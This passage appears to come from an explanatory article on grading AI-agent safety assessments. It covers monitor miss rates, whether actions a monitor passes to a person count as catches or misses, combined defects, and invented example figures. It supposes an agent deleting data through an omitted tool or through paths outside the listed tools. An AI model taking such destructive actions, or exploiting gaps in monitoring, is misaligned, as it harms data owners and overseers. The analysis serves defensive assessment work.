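Graders should also state how they counted actions that a monitor passed to a person. In the same study, one judge missed 1.4 per cent of dangerous actions if these referrals counted as catches and 9.8 per cent if they counted as misses. In the invented example, referrals should count as misses, because the calculation already includes the approvers' failure on demand and counting referrals as catches would credit the approval step twice.

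Other open defects matter because their effects can multiply, as they did at Davis-Besse. If A and B were present during the same three months, nothing would stop a deletion through the omitted tool. The company should then expect about 2.5 losses, while adding the two independent-case figures gives only 0.0275. NRC guidance encouraged inspectors to try such combinations even for green findings. If a combination would be serious, it could be worth checking that the other equipment had been working.

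### What invented numbers can show

The analyst chose all the inputs in this example and could have produced any ranking, so the example is not evidence of how often any real agent destroys data. It does show how sensitive the ranking is to what the monitor and the approvers are assumed to miss. The two defects, the number of attempts and the rule are the same in all three cases, and changing that one assumption is enough to change the order.

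The original order would hold if the rule failed 1 time in 20, because the monitor and the approvers would then have to miss about a third of attempts together before A overtook B, well above the 15 per cent in the worst case. A company can put its own figures into the inequality to see which side of the crossing point it is on. Rough estimates will do unless it is close to that point, in which case it should measure the joint misses before choosing.

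The calculation may also omit something important, such as a way for the agent to delete files without the listed tools. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a safety assessment may become invalid when its assumptions fail, and that nobody can check unwritten assumptions. An assessor who ranked the defects by intuition would not write down the assumption about the monitor and the approvers.
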